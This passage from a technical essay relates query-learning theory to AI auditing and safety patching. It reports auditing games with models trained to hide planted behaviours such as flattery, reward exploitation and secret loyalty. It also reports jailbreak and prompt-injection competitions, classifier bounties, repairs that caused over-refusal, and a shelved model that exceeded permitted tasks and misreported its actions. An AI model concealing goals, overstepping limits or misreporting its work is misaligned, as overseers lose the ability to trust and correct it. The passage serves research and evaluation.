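| Letters, digits and # | 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

At depth 4, the model succeeded in 2 of 63 runs with random strings and in 24 with all the aids. Most of the improvement in both of the hardest groups came from the counterexamples. The amount of data probably doesn't explain this improvement, because 12 rounds of 250 counterexamples also total 3,000. However, each cluster can stand for many strings.

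Clustering helped with both alphabets. On three-letter targets of depth 2, success fell from 85.7% to 47.6% when the program listed individual strings instead. The other aids had less consistent effects. Removing repair lowered success on the same targets to 66.7% but made no difference on the larger alphabet at depth 2. Removing reflection in that larger-alphabet setting raised success from 77.8% to 88.9%. These comparisons used only about 20 runs each, so one run changes a result by about five percentage points.

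### Why a perfect oracle was not enough

L* would have solved all of these problems. It needs at most nine equivalence queries to learn an automaton with nine states, and the language models were allowed at least twelve. By the bound given earlier, it also needs up to about 370 membership queries for an alphabet of three letters and counterexamples of up to 32 letters. The language models could not ask membership queries, which may explain part of their failure.

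Another cause that Liu and colleagues observed is that the models sometimes proposed expressions that were invalid or that mislabelled strings already in the prompt. Unlike a majority-vote learner, a language model can return to a rule that a counterexample has refuted, and it may then learn nothing new from the next counterexample.

The repair step is meant to prevent this, but after three failed tries the program keeps the best one, which may still contradict earlier answers. Some of the benefit of repair may also come from extra information, since the program compares each repair attempt with the target. Even a consistent learner can run out of rounds if it keeps proposing long expressions that fit the known strings but fail on others.

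These failures depend heavily on the model. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 85.7% of the depth-4 targets, compared with 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b. The counterexamples therefore contained enough information for a stronger learner to solve many of the problems the weaker one failed.

### Retraining on failures

In these experiments, the counterexamples stay in the prompt and the model's weights never change. A program can check each new expression against every earlier counterexample, and a bad revision does no lasting damage. By contrast, a developer who retrains a model on reported failures changes weights that also produce the model's other behaviour. The developer can retest the old failures, but has no program that lists every input on which the new model differs from the previous one.

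Retraining a model on corrected failures can also fix failures that were not in the training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have secret behaviours, such as flattering users. They wanted the models to hide these behaviours, but the models often confessed when asked. An automated red team then collected prompts that produced confessions, another model rewrote the replies to remove them, and the researchers trained on the rewritten replies. The models then confessed far less often on prompts that were not in the training data. Training worked better when it also included the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

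However, this retraining fixed only the confessions. The models still flattered users, and auditors could still discover some of the secrets in other ways.

*Where RL Breaks* (2026) found a similar benefit for reasoning errors. A small model, OLMo2-1B, solved school mathematics problems 24% of the time when it used certain phrases, such as "Let's recheck", and 44% of the time when it didn't. The researchers used these phrases to find more training text. After training on that text, the model used the phrases more often and succeeded more often after using them.

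Safety training tends to reduce a type of failure without eliminating it. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) draws this conclusion about prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested a lighter kind of patch, a small learned prefix. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the prefix cut Llama-2-7B's rate of toxic responses from 92.5% to 18.3%, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.6 points. For Aya-23, the toxic rate fell from 88.3% to 1.7%, but the MMLU score dropped from 50.8% to 43.6%.

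### Damage to nearby behaviour

A general test such as MMLU can miss damage close to the repaired failure. To test for such damage, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 400 harmful requests that particular models had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours. Some neighbours kept the request's structure but had a harmless purpose, and others used its dangerous words in an innocent question.

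They then tested four repair methods on four models, using 50 failures for each model. These methods push the model's internal state towards refusal while it runs, without changing its weights. The table shows three of the sixteen combinations.

| Model and method | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless neighbours answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaSteer | 40.1%, 92.5% | 98.6%, 94.2% |
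| Llama-3.1-8B, CAST | 31.2%, 81.5% | 97.1%, 70.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, AST | 18.2%, 87.1% | 98.8%, 28.4% |

The repairs generalized well to harmful variants, but some also made the models refuse harmless requests. After the third repair, Gemma refused most of the harmless neighbours. A red team that reported only harmful compliance would have rated this among Gemma's best repairs. The second repair lowered Llama's MMLU score by 0.07 points, so a developer who tracked only harmful requests and general ability would have missed the new refusals.

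Since the weights did not change, these figures may not apply to retraining. But they show that a patch can cover a whole family of attacks, as some of the formal work assumes, and still approximate the target poorly.

Fixing one failure can also create new ones or undo earlier fixes. In an example from *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025), several methods corrected a wrong word in a computer command, but two introduced a new error earlier in the same command. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even if the new data is harmless. They also found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up considerably altered the results of a safety test. A developer could therefore mistake random variation for a lost fix, or overlook a real loss.

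None of these experiments finds failures and retrains over many rounds while retesting every earlier failure. Canesse and colleagues leave interference between many repairs for future work. Experiments with repeated retraining and retesting are needed because the counts in the proofs about failure reports depend on the assumption that the learner doesn't forget.

### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is. The auditors are learning the model, so every prompt they send is a membership query.

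Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four teams of researchers. The company had trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts through an API, failed despite extensive efforts.

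The result suggests that queries alone were much less useful, but only one team worked under that restriction, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other teams received both weights and data, so the result does not show which mattered. Training data can suggest what the hidden objective is, which lets auditors choose prompts to test that idea instead of searching without a hypothesis.

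Researchers cannot easily collect more results of this kind, because people cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large trial. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives these reasons for building AI agents to do the auditing.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor to run the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

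The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens while investigating, and then had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess described it. The agent played each game 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three other ways of querying the model raised this figure when a helper model generated many varied inputs for the agent:

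- With text completion, the target model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.
- With user sampling, the target model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. The agent succeeded in 53.2% of runs.
- With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target model's reply. The agent succeeded in 51.6% of runs.

When the agent had to write these inputs itself, it did no better than with chat. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. All three methods need only inputs and outputs, but an API that accepts only chat messages may not allow them.

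How the researchers planted the behaviour made a large difference. Half of the models had learned it from documents that described it, and the other half from example conversations. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, probably because they reproduced material resembling those documents. Models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession were the hardest to audit, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on them. When a flaw arises by accident, the training data may contain no documents describing it for an auditor to recover.

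### How a model can reveal its own trigger

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everybody else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. With a helper and user sampling, in which the model writes messages for imaginary users, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up this clue.

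The lower bound for the single-trigger class assumes that answers on other inputs contain no information about the trigger. It doesn't apply here, because training had left such information in the model's other outputs. This gives auditors a better chance than the worst-case proofs suggest, but they can't rely on such information being there. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it favoured.

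### Access to weights

The agent also tried five tools that read or alter the target model's internal state. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, reduced success across all models from 35.5% to 22.3%. It often made the model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

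These results do not contradict the 2025 game, where the human teams with weights also had training data. The AI auditor was a small model with a short budget, and it missed useful evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing code that only handled the test cases. An internal tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for cheating. The results therefore measure how well this agent used the tools, and a better auditor might gain more from the same access.

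Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

Winning one of these games is far easier than exact learning. The auditor knows the model has a planted behaviour, gets ten guesses and needs only a rough description. An auditor who correctly guesses "favours Russia's interests in policy discussions" still cannot predict the model's reply to a particular question. In a real audit, the model may have no serious flaws or several, and finding one doesn't show that there are no others.

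### Estimating a fairness gap

*Audit Me If You Can* estimates a single fairness measure, the fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's ranking scores for two groups of people. For a system that detects toxic comments, the ranking score is the chance that it rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one.

The auditor starts with a small sample of queries, then trains two substitute models whose answers stay close to the audited model's. One substitute has the largest fairness gap that training can produce and the other has the smallest, so the true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then queries the comments on which the substitutes disagree most, and repeats the process until their gaps are close.

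On a toxicity detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method took 144 queries on average to bring the typical error down to 0.02. Stratified sampling, which draws a fixed share of comments from each group, took 5,956, or about 41 times as many. On GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's professions from their biographies, the method took 340 queries and stratified sampling took 1,748. The advantage shrinks when a larger error is acceptable. For an error of 0.05 on the biographies, the method needed 148 queries and stratified sampling 212.

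The audit does not show which comments the model gets wrong. Two models with completely different mistakes can have the same gap, and a model that is equally bad for both groups has no gap. The true gap can also lie outside the range if the substitutes cannot imitate the audited model well enough.

The query counts also leave out the judges' work. The auditor started with about 50,000 comments or biographies that already had correct labels and group information. Someone auditing a new kind of behaviour might first have to pay for such labels.

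### Estimating rare behaviour

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured rare behaviour with fewer tests by approaching it in stages. They studied replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly.

Their test of Qwen3-14B shows how the method works:

1. They ran the model on 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 440 tokens.
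2. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those replies, keeping a change only if the new reply also had at least 440 tokens. This took 900 more runs. The longest tenth of the replies now had at least 645 tokens.
3. They repeated the process from there with another 900 runs. About 33% of the replies now reached 20,000 tokens.
4. They multiplied the fractions. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.0033.

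The method can estimate the frequency of much rarer events. With 3,700 runs, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, produced such a long reply to about one prompt in 3,000. The same number of ordinary random tests would find only about one such reply on average.

Eshra and colleagues report that as few as 200 runs can be enough, but this applies only to common behaviour. In 16 of their 40 tests on open-weight models, they stopped after the first 200 prompts because at least a tenth of those prompts had produced the behaviour. The other 24 tests took between 1,900 and 3,700 runs. The researchers compared the method with ordinary random testing in four cases and found good agreement, but did not check its estimates for the rarest events.

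The probabilities also describe an artificial set of prompts. The method draws random numbers and uses a second model's vocabulary to convert them into strings of 40 tokens. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

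The method also needs a behaviour that can occur partially. A reply of 645 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, so the search can use reply length to identify more promising prompts. A backdoor with a single secret trigger shows no partial behaviour, so the staged search would do no better than guessing.

### Predicting how long a prompt stays safe

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a safe reply on the first attempt may produce an unsafe one on the thousandth. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict a minimum number of attempts before the first unsafe reply. They then use a separate set of prompts to correct the predictions when they are too high.

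An auditor can ask for predictions that hold for about 90% of new prompts. This guarantee does not depend on how accurate the original predictions were, and it still holds if one reply affects the next. But the new prompts must come from the same source as those used for the correction, and the guarantee is an average over all of them. It doesn't identify the 10% of prompts for which the prediction may fail, and an attacker can search for those.

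## Records of red teaming and repeated patching

In those experiments, the researchers knew the right answer or could measure it. The developer of a real product doesn't know the right answer, but may have a record of how many failures people reported and what happened after each fix. The proofs suggest that if the policy stays the same and comes from a class of small Littlestone dimension, and the developer learns as well as possible, the record should show only a few failure reports and then no more.

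Reports can keep coming for other reasons, such as a change of policy or a new model that repeats an old mistake.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A red team must be able to recognise a failure before it can report one. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted to find prompts that made a version of GPT-3 produce false statements, but they first had to decide what "false" should mean.

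The researchers hired people to label 20,000 of the model's statements as true or false by common knowledge. They added a third label because many statements, including opinions and obscure claims, were neither. Two people labelled each statement, and they agreed on only 60.5%. For 11.7%, one person chose "true" and the other chose "false".

The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels, and trained another model to write prompts that would elicit outputs the classifier marked as false. For comparison, they repeated the search with a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. That classifier marked 95% of the resulting outputs as false, but most of them were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim, so a team relying on it would have wrongly reported many of them as false claims.

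The search with the custom classifier found political misinformation, which was much closer to the aim. The classifier was still unreliable on individual statements, identifying only 44% of the false ones in a separate test.

In query-learning terms, the researchers needed 20,000 membership queries before they could ask a useful equivalence query, and they changed the target along the way. They also point out that a developer who can already recognise failures efficiently could filter them out, which leaves less for a red team to do.

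Anthropic's early red teaming shows how a weak judge limits what the developer learns. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 paid workers. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. This choice gives the developer less information than a correction would, because both replies might be unacceptable.

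In the study's one round of repair, Anthropic trained a scoring program on the comparisons from attacks on its largest model, then used the scores to make safer versions. One version picked the best of 16 replies, and another was trained by reinforcement learning to produce replies with high scores. The workers attacked models of three sizes, assigned at random, without knowing which one they had.

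The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as their size increased from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, according to the program's scores, but the workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. The scores are a doubtful measure here because training had pushed the models to maximise them. The ratings were also unreliable. When three reviewers rated a sample of the attacks, their agreement with each other and the attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

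The version that picked the best of 16 replies was the hardest to attack, but Ganguli and colleagues thought it often avoided harm by being evasive. In informal tests, they also found a successful type of attack that does not appear among the 38,961 attacks.

### Competitions against fixed models

Public competitions produce far more reports. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models between 8 March and 6 April 2025. They made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated settings, and over 62,000 succeeded. Automated judges first decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and participants could appeal to human experts. Every model failed on every behaviour the organisers tested.

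Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later competition on prompt injection through emails, files and web pages. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most settings, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

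For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the reports did not run out. This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes that the developer submits a new hypothesis after each counterexample. A competition tests the same hypothesis thousands of times, so one weakness can produce any number of reports. One group of 63 successful attacks, which together worked in 21 settings and on 9 models, used nearly identical texts, so one good repair might have stopped many of them.

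Besides identifying a behaviour as wrong, the reports usually let the developer infer the right one. Each setting includes the user's original request, and the right behaviour is to carry out that request and ignore the attacker.

The two competitions had almost the same overall success rates, about 3.4% and 3.2%, but comparing these rates is not a reliable way to measure agents' progress over the year. The organisers changed the models and settings, and the rule for success became stricter when attacks had to stay hidden. The 2025 total also includes attacks that participants typed directly to the agent, which succeeded much less often than attacks hidden in other material.

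Replaying old attacks gives a better comparison. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because the set includes attacks chosen for having worked on it. The researchers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 settings, so at most 369 were chosen this way for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, about 36% of the others must have worked too. The newer model therefore seems more resistant to these attacks, although replaying them does not test how it would handle new ones. Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on, so a developer should replay an old attack several times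 before concluding that the model now resists it.

### Bounties on successive safety classifiers

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a record of repeated patching. It protects its Claude models with classifiers, programs that block harmful prompts and replies. The hypothesis is the model together with its classifiers, and the target is a written policy on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

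*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme for a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. These participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a universal jailbreak, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

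However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The participants looked only for harmful answers, so these refusals never counted against it. Many of the best reports also exploited the automated grader, which was the weakest part of the system, and did not really defeat the classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four later systems. It classes a report as high-risk if one method gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

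| System | Model it protected | Attempts | High-risk reports | Reports per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and replies | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Replies checked together with their prompts | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap check first, then a fuller one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
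| A detector inside the model first, then a fuller check | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The rate fell by almost three quarters between the first system and the last, and refusals of ordinary traffic stayed rare. But the counts are small and support only part of this decline, with no sign of improvement after the second system. The last three systems received 2, 5 and 1 reports, close to the roughly 1.8, 4.6 and 1.6 we would expect if all three had the same underlying rate.

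The evidence for the first step is stronger. If all four systems had the same rate, the last three would receive eight or fewer of the 21 reports only about 4% of the time. This calculation assumes reports are independent, which they may not be if one skilled person submits several.

Anthropic also changed the bounty's questions and reward structure for the third system, and the guarded model changed twice. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model matters little, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. Rewards probably affect how hard people search. The prototype's bounty paid at most $15,000 per report, whereas the program announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

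The third system also shows why a bounty with no successful entry is not equivalent to a "yes" from an equivalence query. No bounty participant found a method that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Because there were only two possible answers, a report that one was wrong also identified the right one. Anthropic did more than add the reported failures to its training data. Its testers had found two families of attack that the first system was poorly equipped to detect, and Anthropic designed the second system to use the information the first had missed. In the terms of the theory, this was a move to a different hypothesis class. The mistake bounds assume a fixed class that contains the target, so they do not predict how many reports to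 expect after such a change.

Developers and outsiders may also disagree about whether a report is a counterexample. ValueTheMarkets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that more than 1,000 hours of external bounty testing found no universal bypass of Claude Fable 5. Within days of the model's launch on 9 June 2026, researchers claimed to have got around its safeguards. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already publicly available.

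Outsiders cannot easily check such a dispute against the bounty records, because the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbid participants to reveal the jailbreaks, the questions or details of the models without permission. There are good reasons to keep effective jailbreaks secret, but Anthropic could publish records of attempts, hours and verdicts without revealing the jailbreaks.

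### A release that failed its tests

A developer's own tests sometimes reject a hypothesis before the public sees it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. Press coverage up to 29 September gave no new release date.

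This was an equivalence query with the answer "no". The new model was the hypothesis, and OpenAI's internal tests were the oracle. OpenAI presumably has the failed test runs to use as counterexamples. The public knows only the general type of failure, which is close to Angluin's restricted query, where the learner is told that the hypothesis is wrong but gets no counterexample.

This "no" is more reliable than a "yes" would have been, but OpenAI's standard was more like PAC learning than exact learning. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", so a somewhat better model could presumably have passed with some failures remaining.

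According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was also less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. If training for persistence made the model worse at respecting limits, OpenAI's learner undid some of its earlier progress, which the proofs assume doesn't happen.

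Failures had already become more common across earlier versions. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured how often OpenAI's models carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, did in 29.2%.

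The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the models may have detected that they were in a simulation. Greater skill could also explain part of the rise, since an older model might have attempted an attack and failed to complete it. Either way, a new version of a language model can differ from the old one on far more inputs than its developer meant to fix.

### Telling improvement from weaker search

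Suppose the refund shop receives 20 failure reports after one release and 5 after the next. The assistant may have improved, but the testers may also have worked fewer hours, the best testers may have left, or the shop may have become stricter about which reports it accepts. The shop needs data other than the number of reports to distinguish these explanations.

| Possible reason for fewer reports | Data that would test it |
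|---|---|
| Less effort | Hours and attempts for each tester on each version |
| Weaker testers | The same testers' results on the old version, collected at the same time |
| A stricter judge or a changed policy | Old and new transcripts, all judged again under one policy |
| Repairs that cover only the reported inputs | Results on new variants of the old failures |
| More refusals of everything | The refusal rate on acceptable requests |

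The second row is probably the most useful. If the shop assigns testers at random to the old or new assistant without telling them which is which, effort and skill should be about equal for both. Ganguli and colleagues assigned models in this way, and Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names. The testers should also have had equal practice on both versions. The organisers of the 2025 competition warn that the failure rate of OpenAI's o3 may look too high because it joined late.

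Detecting whether a repair has reduced a rare failure requires very large trials. A developer would need roughly 2.4 million attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a repair halved the first rate in the classifier table. The largest round in that table had 695,000 attempts.

Two teams working separately can also compare their lists to estimate roughly how many failures neither has found. Suppose one team finds 20 distinct failures, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it may have found about half of all the failures. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the teams have found 25. The estimate will be too low if some failures are much harder to find than others, and it can't show whether there is a secret trigger that neither team could guess.

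To test whether reports run out as the theory predicts, a developer would need to keep the policy fixed through many releases, retest every earlier failure after each patch, and count only distinct new failures. Without the retests, the developer couldn't tell why reports keep arriving. If old failures keep returning, later training is undoing earlier repairs. If old failures stay fixed and new ones still arrive at the same rate, then either the policy is hard to learn from failure reports or each repair generalizes too little to similar inputs.
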